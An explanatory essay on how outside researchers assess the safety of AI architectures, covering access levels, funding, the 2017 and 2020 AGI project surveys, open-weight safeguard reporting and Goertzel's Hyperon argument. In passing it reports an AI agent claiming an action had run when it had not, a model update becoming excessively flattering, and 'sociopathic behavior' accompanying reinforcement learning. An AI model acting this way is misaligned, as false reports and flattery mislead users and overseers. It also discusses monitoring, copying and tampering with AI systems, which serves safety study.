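# Independent researchers and the safety analysis of AI architectures their designers have not assessed

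## Who analyses AI designs from outside, and what they can see

Outside safety analysts study AI designs from organisations they do not belong to, and describe how a system works and what could go wrong with it. Designers often do this themselves. A company that sells a chatbot usually publishes a system card, a report on the model that includes its safety tests. Other designs come with much less safety information. Scientists publish plans for machines that nobody has built, investors fund ideas that exist only in outline, and some companies release models and say almost nothing about risk. When the designers have made no serious assessment, an outsider may attempt one, usually from papers, code and public statements.

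### Architectures, on paper and built

An architecture is the set of components in an AI system, together with what each one computes, how they connect and what they optimise. For example, an imaginary robot that tidies a living room might have four components. A perception module turns camera images into an estimate of what is in the room and where. A world model predicts how the room would look after a given action. A planner runs many possible sequences of actions through the world model and picks the one with the best predicted score. A reward function calculates that score by subtracting a point for every object on the floor that is visible to the camera. Putting a toy in its box and pushing it under the sofa therefore earn the same score, and pushing is quicker. A reader can spot this problem from the description, before anyone builds the robot.

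Many AI designs use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the agent's behaviour during training and so shapes what the agent comes to pursue. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI built on the same principles as the brain, illustrates this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019. If programmers fixed MuZero's reward at zero, it would produce random outputs forever, because its learning and planning machinery supplies no goal of its own.

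A paper design is an architecture that someone has described in a publication but not yet built at the intended scale. Examples include Yann LeCun's proposal for "autonomous machine intelligence" and the plan in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a book chapter in which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Such descriptions can lack detail. Silver and Sutton explain in a few paragraphs how a user would steer the agent's rewards. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number, so that the request "improve my fitness" might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. An analyst cannot run that plan but can reason about it, as Byrnes did in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

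A built system exists as code, a trained model or a product. Anyone with enough access can give it inputs and record the outputs, or remove a component and see what changes. Researchers can settle an argument this way only when the system has been built.

### First-party, third-party and secondhand

A risk assessment is first-party if the organisation that designed the system carries it out, and third-party if anyone else does, even if the designers help. Secondhand analysis is third-party work based on what others have published, without the designers' private knowledge.

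*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing and model access. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests and keep the work going over time. By that standard, someone who critiques a paper from home is free to use their own judgement, but may have no means of running an experiment if their argument needs one.

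### What an outsider can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts access to AI systems into levels. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and study outputs. Gray-box access adds some internals. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the values it computes as it runs) and its architecture. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers source code, training data and the company's own test results. For the leading companies' systems, third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes output-only testing as insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, but acknowledges that deeper access may create security problems for developers.

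Outsiders can question a closed commercial model at length and still not know its architecture. If a design exists only on paper, the architecture is all they can examine. Models with open weights give outsiders the most to study, since anyone can download and run them, although their developers usually don't release the training data.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how much outsiders miss. His median guess was that the information from a job at a leading company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He ranked architecture and algorithms as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. The most important was how companies train their models to be safe and what problems come up.

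That is less encouraging than it looks for people who analyse architectures from outside. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time, and a newcomer without those contacts would know less. His view of architecture is also about transformer-like models, the family that includes today's large language models. The unpublished details could matter a great deal for a different kind of system. He also expects the leading company to grow more secretive as AI begins to speed up its own development.

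### Who pays, and what criticism costs

Some outside analysts work alone, on a grant or a fellowship. Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a Research Fellow at Astera. The sums in this part of the field are small. In 2026 EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker, announced the closure of its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Individuals can apply, but the new fund's managers think the field lacks organisations, and someone who wants to spend a year analysing other people's designs may not be the kind of founder they are looking for.

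A researcher in this position sees only what the public can see. They have no privileged access to lose, so they can be blunt about a famous scientist's plan. The main risks are running out of money and being ignored. Testing commercial products is riskier. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers who probe companies' models may lose their access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour.

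Academics have salaries, and most of their outside money does not come from technology companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 61% of papers at top AI conferences had funding and that Big Tech paid for about 10%. Public and non-profit bodies were the main funders. The count covers only direct funding that authors acknowledge and excludes authors with company affiliations, so it probably understates industry's influence. Some company money also reaches academics indirectly, for example through the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund has paid for projects at universities including Toronto and Illinois, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

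An academic can read papers and run open models without anyone's permission, but work on closed models may depend on free credits or special access from the developer. Drawing on the scholar Meredith Whittaker, Adan and colleagues worry that people who rely on industry's infrastructure will avoid findings that could jeopardise their access, even if nobody censors them. Their study covered twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind it achieved partial independence at most. The sample is small and the study was based on documents, but the pattern also held in the international exercises. The institutes in charge of those exercises also ran the models, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data, with no record of running a model itself.

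Specialist evaluators mainly test leading models. METR, a nonprofit, is the best known, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work with public money. These organisations are fairly small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put METR at 31 full-time staff and the UK institute's technical side at 50. Nonprofit evaluators are typically funded by grants and donations, but they also need access to models, sometimes before release, and a developer who dislikes their results can refuse access next time.

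An embedded assessor works inside the laboratory but is employed by an outside organisation, as some people now do at Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded assessors can see more than any other outsiders, including internal records, and have signed the most restrictive terms about what they can publish. A dispute with the laboratory could end the arrangement for the assessor's whole organisation.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

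In notes on third-party risk assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, Shlegeris separates two jobs that people often treat as one. Fact generation produces new information about a system, for instance by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Evidence analysis judges how much risk the available information implies. METR's tests of dangerous capabilities are fact generation, while its review of a risk report by Anthropic is evidence analysis. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He also suspects that, when danger is greatest, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest.

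Analysing a design that exists only on paper is almost entirely evidence analysis, because there is no system to study for new facts. The most similar projects in Shlegeris's classification are AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which both score companies on public information.

Shlegeris also distinguishes analyses by what readers can check. An assessor with inside access may base a conclusion on facts that the report leaves out, so readers have to trust the assessor. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he means no criticism by it and says he will probably change the name. Readers can follow every step of a secondhand analysis, but a fact that the designer has kept private might overturn the whole argument.

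Outside assessors also have to decide how to rate a company that discloses nothing about its security. If they make a best guess, a company with unusually bad security benefits from keeping quiet. If they count silence as failure, the company can tell its staff that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch at first counted Google's silence as failure, and Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind found the site less credible for it. He also contrasts assessments of present risk with assessments of whether a developer is prepared for later risk, which depend on much more contentious assumptions about the future. Anyone who assesses an unbuilt design has to make assumptions of that sort.

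A reader commenting on the post raised the conflict between keeping access and speaking freely, comparing assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about Enron's books because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning", but replied that Redwood Research mostly avoids it because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. That seems fair, though Redwood advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it has something to lose.

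The post itself contains a milder version of the same problem. Public comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better, but they also make it riskier for a company to share private information with the assessor. An assessor who needs that information therefore has a reason not to rank companies. Shlegeris's table lists METR's Frontier Risk Report as deliberately making comparison between companies very hard. Secondhand analysts don't depend on private information, so they can rank companies freely.

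### Why some designs go unexamined

One reason designers have not assessed their own architectures is that they think safety will be straightforward. Byrnes complains that prominent researchers periodically propose powerful reinforcement learning agents and assume they already know, at least in outline, how to make them care about people. Byrnes is a critic, and Silver and Sutton do sketch a solution. Silver has also endorsed the view that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Still, a designer who believes they roughly know the solution has little reason to commission a long study of how it might fail.

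Another reason designers leave architectures unassessed is that they have few safety staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated the share of employees in safety teams at five large AI companies, with figures ranging from under 1% to under 5%. Meta described its safety work as "integrated into" capabilities research. According to the review, Chinese companies often do not attempt safety at all. Some designers also think the concern is mistaken. The leaders of one of the five companies put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about zero.

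Most of the outside researchers who might assess these architectures work on other systems. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 90% of researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, were focused on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn first by predicting human-written text. The figure is his own impression, and nobody seems to have measured the share directly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a similar picture, with 38 of 604 full-time technical staff, about 6%, listed under reinforcement learning safety, brain-like AGI and agent foundations (the theory of how idealised agents reason and choose). Byrnes is the only entry under brain-like AGI. The staff numbers are intuitive guesses from team pages and published work, and a large "miscellaneous" category leaves a good deal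 of the work unspecified.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and counted 2,182 on AI safety. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of them. Only 13 were mainly about auditing and third-party evaluation. The classification has no category for safety analyses of proposed architectures. The closest is probably agent foundations, which fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold from 34. The count also leaves out blogs and forums, where Byrnes and Shlegeris publish much of their work.

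It makes sense for most safety researchers to study language models, because these are what companies have built and what people use. Shlegeris adds that no publicly known change of architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, has been important for understanding alignment. Byrnes objects that the lessons will not carry over to a different kind of machine. He argues that a language model gets its broadly decent behaviour from imitating human text, and that an agent that learns from reward has no such source. The two positions are compatible as long as new systems stay within the transformer family and learn mostly by imitation. However, companies have been adding more reinforcement learning to their language models, and Byrnes reported in 2025 that "small-but-increasing amounts of sociopathic behavior" had come with it.

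## Finding out whether the designers have assessed the risks

Before independent researchers analyze the safety of an architecture, they should check whether its designers have already done so. This takes longer than it sounds because designers write about safety in many places. A researcher who misses the relevant appendix may spend months on a problem that somebody has already dealt with.

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute checked this for a whole field. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active project to build AGI and recorded, among other things, what each had done about safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the survey with better search methods. Both surveys are now out of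 date, but the second has an appendix with the evidence for each project, so readers can see the basis for its judgements.

### Where to look and what to record

A search naturally starts with the paper that introduces the design and later papers by the same people, then moves to the code repository, the project's website, the company's policies, and talks and interviews. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found statements about safety in less likely places. Peter Voss, who leads the company AGi3, acknowledged "risks and dangers" about five minutes into a 2015 video interview. The founder of the company Monad gave his views on safety in Quora answers, and Charles Simon, who created the program Brain Simulator II, gave his in a book. Someone who read only the technical documents would probably have concluded that none of the three had discussed safety.

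Papers are easy to miss as well. In 2017 Baum recorded no position on safety for Leabra, a computer model of human cognition based on the biology of the brain. He had overlooked a paper from that year with some initial ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. The 2020 survey corrected the mistake, but it lists Leabra's new rating as "moderate" in the introduction to the appendix and "active" in the entry itself. Both surveys also relied mainly on searches in English, and an analyst who doesn't read Chinese is likely to miss much of what Chinese developers have published.

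The record of a search matters most when the search finds nothing. An outsider who finds no public information about an assessment can report "none found", but can rarely know that no assessment exists. That report is useful to others only if the analyst writes down when they looked, what they read or watched, which search terms and languages they used, and which version of the design they had in mind. When they do find something, they should keep the exact words and an archived copy, because websites change.

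Fitzgerald and colleagues gave a source for most of the safety statements they found, sometimes down to the minute of a video. They were less careful with projects where they found no position on safety. For most of these, they wrote only "unspecified" and did not note where they had looked.

### Sorting what turns up

An outsider who looks for a risk assessment may find nothing, a brief assurance, an argued dismissal, a general company policy or a real assessment. The 2020 survey has examples of most of these, although its categories are different.

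How much can be inferred from a project's silence about safety depends on the project. The survey found no statement about AGI safety from Blue Brain, a large Swiss project to simulate the mouse brain, or from Astrum, a company whose founder had taken a job elsewhere and which may have had no full-time staff left. Blue Brain's neuroscientists may not have thought AGI safety was relevant to them, and Astrum may have had nobody to write a safety report. It would be more suspicious if a company said nothing about the safety of one model but published long safety reports on its others.

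Some designers offer only a brief assurance that their system will be safe, without showing why. The developers of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, wrote that an AGI should be able to behave much more ethically than any human being, and that their detailed design work had "done nothing to degrade this belief". A small company called Susaro promised so much built-in safety that it would be "virtually impossible" for its systems to become unfriendly. An analyst can learn from these statements what the designers believe, but still has to do nearly all of the safety analysis.

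Some designers give reasons for dismissing the risks, and an analyst should answer them. Cerenaut Research, an Australian company, published a blog post arguing that groups worried about extinction may do harm by distracting the public from damage that AI is already causing. That argument is about where the public should direct its attention, so even if it's correct, Cerenaut's own design could still be dangerous. Other dismissals are closer to bare opinion. Suzanne Gildert of the robotics company Sanctuary AI told an interviewer that it was better to have more intelligence in the world and that she didn't see AGI as a threat to humanity.

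A general company policy is probably the easiest thing to mistake for an assessment. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave CommAI, a Facebook project to develop general-purpose agents, some credit for safety because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI, which expresses concern about AI safety, even though they found no direct involvement by CommAI itself. They gave Microsoft's AI research group no credit for its extensive safety work on aircraft, which had nothing to do with AGI. The Microsoft decision seems right, but the Facebook one seems too generous, because a company-wide policy only matters here if it applies to the system in question. The analyst therefore has to check which models the policy covers and whether research prototypes are among them.

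A real assessment identifies ways in which the particular design could cause harm and the components that would be responsible. It gives evidence, or at least an argument, about how likely the harm is and what would reduce it. It doesn't have to conclude that the system is safe. Some academic projects in the survey had made a start. The AERA researchers, based at Reykjavik University, had written about keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself, and argued that certain design principles would make this easy. A paper from the LIDA project at the University of Memphis discussed the difficulty of defining human ethics precisely enough to program. A paper on one problem doesn't assess a whole design, but an outsider can build on it. The same is true of Silver and Sutton's few paragraphs on steering an agent's rewards, which at least propose a mechanism.

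### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. For the 2020 survey, the team started from that list and their own knowledge, then searched earlier technical surveys, the field's main journal and conference proceedings, Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. They also used three new sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from people who had read the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. The team separately listed another 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little evidence of doing so.

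Each project received one of four codes for safety. "Active" meant dedicated efforts to address AGI safety. "Moderate" meant that the project acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated efforts. "Dismissive" meant that its members argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided. "Unspecified" meant that the authors had too little information to decide. They also went back and applied the same rules to projects from 2017, with these results:

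| Projects | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as found by the first survey | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, with projects found later | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

The first survey missed 24 projects that were already active in 2017 and still going in 2020, plus one that had since stopped. Six of them had no public presence in 2017, so the survey could not have found them. Most of the missed projects were small, and many were found only through the new sources. Of the 39 projects first listed in 2020, 26 came from Crunchbase, GitHub or readers.

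The first search also favoured projects that work on safety. Subtracting the first row of the table from the second leaves the 25 projects it missed, of which three (12%) were active on safety, compared with 29% of the original 45. This bias makes sense, since a project with the staff to do safety research is also more likely to have a website and publications. Estimates of how common safety work is will probably be too high if they are based on the best-known projects.

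Baum reported in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. In the 2020 figures, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) and five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%) were either active or moderate, a fairly small gap that would have reversed if one more of the 13 academic projects had been in either category.

The survey's overview figure has a more serious weakness. It divides the 72 projects into those "engaged on safety" and those "not engaged on safety", and the second group combines four projects that openly dismissed the concern with 38 that had made no public statement. A reader of the figure can't tell which are which. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, had said that he didn't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity, and his project appears under the same heading as dozens whose leaders' views are unknown.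 The executive summary then states that most projects are not adequately addressing safety. The survey acknowledges elsewhere that some may have been working on it privately, but a separate colour for "no statement found" would have made this clear in the figure.

The "active" code has the opposite problem, because some projects earned it very easily. OpenCog and Susaro were both coded "active" because of the assurances quoted above. Susaro's leader, Richard Loosemore, had also dismissed a class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent, but under the survey's rules a project that was both active and dismissive counted as active. A company called Cognitive Science & Solutions got the same code for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Simon's project was coded only "moderate", although he had devoted a chapter of his book to the threats from AGI.

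Even when a project deserved the label "active", the label described the organisation's safety efforts, not whether anyone had examined a given design. DeepMind qualified because it was collaborating with OpenAI on long-term safety research. A project could do plenty of such research and still publish a new architecture without discussing its risks. The number of projects that had assessed their own designs was probably well below 18.

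Fitzgerald and colleagues sent drafts for comment to several people, including Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog and SingularityNET, and Marek Rosa, who led GoodAI. Rosa also suggested projects that the first survey had missed. Asking them was sensible because people inside a field know who else is in it and can correct mistakes about their own work, but they also have an interest in how their projects are coded. OpenCog and GoodAI were both coded "active", but there is little reason to suspect lobbying, because OpenCog was also coded "active" in 2017, GoodAI reported having a dedicated safety team, and SingularityNET was coded "unspecified". It would still have helped to publish the changes the commenters asked for.

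Neither survey is a guide to the present, because both came out before ChatGPT. The 2020 survey also left out projects that only did deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to go through one by one.

### What open-weight developers report now

A more recent check covers models that anyone can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked at organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025 and selected the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model. The download figures are from 15 October 2025, so newer models are missing.

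Developers have a particular reason to assess open-weight models before release, because they cannot recall them afterwards. When OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard. Six of the ten developers mentioned removing harmful material from the training data. Alibaba and Google gave this at most three sentences each for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM gave it its own section. Some of the six were describing later stages of training, although filtering at the first stage may do more to stop people from restoring a dangerous ability afterwards. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to be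 harmful. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist such tampering, releasing it in stages, or any way to trace copies and modified versions. DeepSeek, LG AI Research, GSAI-ML and Z.AI mentioned none of the five safeguards.

The team also checked six image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. The reports on two of them, FLUX and Wan, had a few sentences about filtering data for safety. The other four reports didn't cover any of the five safeguards.

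These counts cover only what developers reported, and the review notes that "no mention" doesn't mean that a developer did nothing. It also didn't assess whether the reported safeguards were effective. A developer with a row of blanks may still have worked on safety, because the review left out ordinary safety training and separate filtering models such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which users can switch off.

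Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gaps: developers may not use these safeguards, they may use them without saying so, or good methods may not exist yet. The third explains the gap in tamper-resistant training fairly well. In independent tests, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, so a developer might reasonably decide not to use them. It explains the gap in tampering tests less well, because OpenAI ran such tests before releasing gpt-oss, and a developer that can train a leading model can presumably afford to retrain it a few times to see what happens. The count for tampering tests, one out of ten, is therefore more worrying than the zeros.

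### Goertzel's argument for Hyperon

When designers write about safety at length, as Goertzel does, it's harder to decide whether they have assessed their design. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new version of OpenCog, rewritten mostly from scratch and intended to reach and exceed human-level intelligence. Hyperon combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that evolve, all working on a shared store of knowledge. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argued that running Hyperon on ASI Chain, a decentralised network with no central owner, is the best available way to avoid disaster as AI begins to improve itself.

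He thinks that the outcome depends on seven "hinges", and he gives an answer for Hyperon on each:

1. Chokepoint: will AGI need giant data centres that governments can monitor? Hyperon is built to run on ordinary, scattered computers, so a pause enforced through data centres wouldn't stop it.
2. Observability: can people see what the system is doing? They can read Hyperon's chains of reasoning, search its knowledge and inspect the programs it evolves.
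3. Takeoff: will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? Goertzel doesn't claim to know, but he expects Hyperon to improve in steps that people can follow.
4. Forkability: can someone take a copy and use it for their own ends? They could copy the code, but the copy would lose the shared knowledge and cooperating agents of the full network.
5. Lead-scaling: will the network stay ahead of breakaway copies? It should, because it improves faster as more people join.
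6. Offence and defence: does AI give attackers or defenders the bigger advantage? A network with thousands of independent participants can spot attacks and fix weaknesses quickly.
7. Stewardship: who is in charge, and are they competent and well-meaning? The participants would govern the network together, within constitutional limits, instead of a company or a state.

Goertzel discusses a particular design and says where his case is weakest, which is very different from the assurance that OpenCog gave in 2020. He acknowledges that a terrorist group with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network might still be able to make a devastating bioweapon, that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself, and that he and his colleagues have no proven way to stop the richest participants from taking over its governance. His objection to ordinary open-weight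 models, that anyone can train the safety out of them, is consistent with what Casper and colleagues found.

However, the hinges are mostly about who can copy, watch or control Hyperon, and none is about what Hyperon itself would be trying to do. Goertzel calls the minimum standard "acatastrophe", meaning that an AGI doesn't destroy or seriously harm humanity, and he accepts that somebody still has to meet it whichever architecture they choose. To explain how Hyperon's own design would meet it, he mentions a goal system designed to preserve Hyperon's goals as it rewrites itself, and leaves the details to other work.

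An assessment would have to start with that goal system, especially since the 2023 paper seems to describe goals differently. In it, Goertzel describes intelligence as a self-organising process in which goals can disappear and new ones emerge, and says that Hyperon is meant to pursue both these emergent goals and those it represents explicitly. Perhaps some goals are protected while others can change. If so, the designers need to explain which goals are protected, which component protects them, and what would happen if that component failed.

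Claims about observability, forkability and takeoff also need evidence. Observability is the easiest to test, because the team could plant a harmful change in a running copy of Hyperon and time how long inspectors take to find it. Even if every step of reasoning is readable, there may be far too many to read, and Hyperon's neural networks won't be readable in the same way. A commenter on the post described an AI agent that reported completing an action that had never run. A separate check of the actual results, not a more readable model, caught the error. For forkability, the team could cut a copy off from the network and measure how much ability it loses, particularly at dangerous tasks. Takeoff is harder to test. Small steps won't help much if they come faster than people can follow them. Unfinished Hyperon software already exists, so its developers could begin with small versions of the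 first two tests.

The 2020 survey's rules could classify both a project with this essay and a project with a one-line promise as "active". A more useful record would list the risks Goertzel has argued about, the ones he says are unsolved, and any tests found in a search. He says he has discussed the goal system at fair length elsewhere, so an analyst would have to read that work before writing "none found" next to the goal system.

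## Describing the architecture from public sources

An outside analyst has to describe a design before working out what could go wrong with it. An analyst who misdescribes a component may warn about a danger the system doesn't have, or miss one it does. Readers, including the designers, should therefore be able to check every statement in the description without asking the analyst for its source.

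### Fixing the version and the date

AI systems change quickly, so a description needs a version and a date. This is easy for published code because version-control tools give each saved state, or commit, its own identifier. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the code of 13 open-source coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Rombaut examined each agent at a particular commit and gave file names and line numbers for his claims, so readers can check them against the same code.

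In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied eleven coding agents in July 2026, eight of which they had already examined in April. By July, three of their April observations needed substantive revision. If they hadn't dated the first edition, nobody could have told whether they had made mistakes or the developers had changed the programs.

The version outsiders can read may also differ from the one people use. Anthropic had not published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, so Rombaut left it out. Barbaste and colleagues included it, using a copy of the source that had been circulating since March 2026, and warned that the program Anthropic was shipping in July might differ. Rombaut's rule is stricter and makes his work easier to check, but it excludes a very popular agent.

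Paper designs also change, as authors post revised drafts and describe updated plans in talks. The analyst should therefore identify the draft, give the date of the talk, and archive both.

### Ranking the sources

Sources on the same system often conflict, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing between them. For a built system, a sensible order of preference is code, the technical paper, official documentation, talks and interviews, and press coverage. Code comes first because it is what the computer runs, and the other sources are people's descriptions of the system.

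Even a careful technical paper can differ from the code released with it. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from GitHub complaints and from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce published results. In one, the paper described scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezed both into the range from 0 to 1. About half of the mismatches affected the algorithm or the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. An analyst who wants to know what a system optimises should therefore check the loss function in the code, even if the paper gives a clear equation for it.

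The 92 cases don't show how common such mismatches are, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych went looking for them. They also tested whether language models could find the mismatches, given the paper and the code. The best of 22 models found 46.7%. Newer models may do better, but an analyst shouldn't treat a model's failure to find a mismatch as proof that the paper and code agree.

Documentation is more reliable on some subjects than on others. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked files in which developers explain a project's layout to coding agents. They estimated that only 2.2% of 41,090 claims about where files and folders were located were wrong. They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.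 Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has.

A designer might state a safety claim as a rule of the architecture, for instance that only one module can send commands to the outside world. The analyst should then look for the code that enforces the rule. If that code isn't public, the analyst should record the claim only as the designer's.

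When two sources conflict, the description should keep both. *ReproBridge* (2026) presents a system for making machine-learning research easier to reproduce. Where a paper and its code disagree, the system follows the paper but notes where each version appears. In one case the paper gave a learning rate, the size of the steps a model takes in training, of 0.0001, while the code used 0.001. Following the paper makes sense for someone trying to reproduce the reported work, but a safety analyst describing a running system should follow the code. The *ReproBridge* team also recorded contradictions separately from details that the paper leaves out. This is worth copying because a contradiction means that somebody made a mistake or changed the design, while an omission is often harmless.

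The ranking has exceptions. If a design has no code, or only a small prototype, the paper comes first. Code also gives little information about why a component exists, and a designer may explain it only in an interview. With neural networks, the code usually defines the structure and the training procedure but not what the network will learn.

The best order for reading the sources may also differ from their rank. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) worked out the architecture of five coding agents from documentation and public discussion before examining any code. It then traced each part to the files that implemented it and assigned every source file to exactly one component. This takes longer than starting with the code, but it reveals code that the documentation omits and components that exist only in the documentation.

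### Stated, inferred or guessed

Each statement in the description should carry one of three marks:

- **Stated**: the designers published it, in words or in code, and the entry gives the exact place.
- **Inferred**: the analyst worked it out from published facts, and the entry gives the reasoning.
- **Guessed**: the analyst thinks it likely but has no direct evidence, and the entry says what would settle it.

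Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates it. A "Confident" estimate is meant to be accurate to within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of 30, in either direction. These labels are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. If a company later publishes a figure 50 times higher than a "Speculative" estimate, the label was clearly wrong, whereas an analyst who had written "probably" could say they had allowed for the error.

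Some of these estimates rely on general knowledge to fill gaps. If a Google paper doesn't name the hardware, Epoch AI may assume Google used its own chips of the corresponding generation. That is a guess in the sense used here, although a well-informed one.

The sample entry below draws on Rombaut's 2026 study. For each agent, he recorded what the code does, how he classified it and where the evidence is, and he noted his uncertainty when the code was ambiguous. The entry describes a repair loop in Aider, an open-source coding agent, which runs after the language model has edited some code. It covers the commit that Rombaut analysed.

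| Statement about Aider's repair loop | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| After the model edits the code, Aider runs an automatic code checker and the project's tests. | Stated | Code, base_coder.py, line 932, as read by Rombaut |
| If either fails, Aider sends the error output to the model and asks for another attempt, up to a set limit. | Stated | Same place |
| The user chooses which files to give the model. The model cannot search for others. | Stated | Code, as read by Rombaut |
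| The loop does not judge the quality of an edit beyond whether it passes the checks. | Inferred | Only a failed check triggers another attempt |
| Most users leave the limit on attempts at its default. | Guessed | People seldom change defaults; a user survey would settle it |
| The developers' own assessment of the loop's risks | Not yet searched | |

The entry attributes the facts about the code to Rombaut, so readers know that whoever wrote the entry may not have opened the file. The inferred statement is probably the most useful for thinking about risks, and also the easiest to overturn, because anyone who finds another quality check elsewhere in Aider can correct it immediately. Writing "not yet searched" in the last row keeps readers from mistaking a gap in the analyst's work for a gap in the developers' work.

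An analyst can easily lose the marks that distinguish guesses from facts when moving from the description to the argument. A guess about how two modules connect may appear ten pages later as a fact, with the argument for a serious risk depending on it. The analyst should repeat the mark wherever the argument relies on the guess.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

A large team applied many of these practices in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026). The Index describes 30 AI agents, products that can do tasks such as filling in web forms or updating customer records with little supervision. It uses public information and correspondence with developers to document each product feature by feature, whereas the surveys of AGI projects coded each project's general attitude to safety.

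The team used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for important agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with other databases and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. To qualify, an agent had to work fairly independently, pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be widely searched for, or have a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI governance. The agent had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without software engineering skills, and thirty agents met all the criteria.

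Each of the 30 agents has 45 fields, covering subjects such as its price, legal owner, memory, stop controls and safety tests, which makes 1,350 fields. Seven authors filled them in, each specialising in certain kinds of field instead of certain agents, so that the same expert could judge a subject such as containment by one standard for every agent. The disadvantage is that no one may have formed a complete picture of any one agent. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 fields by discussion.

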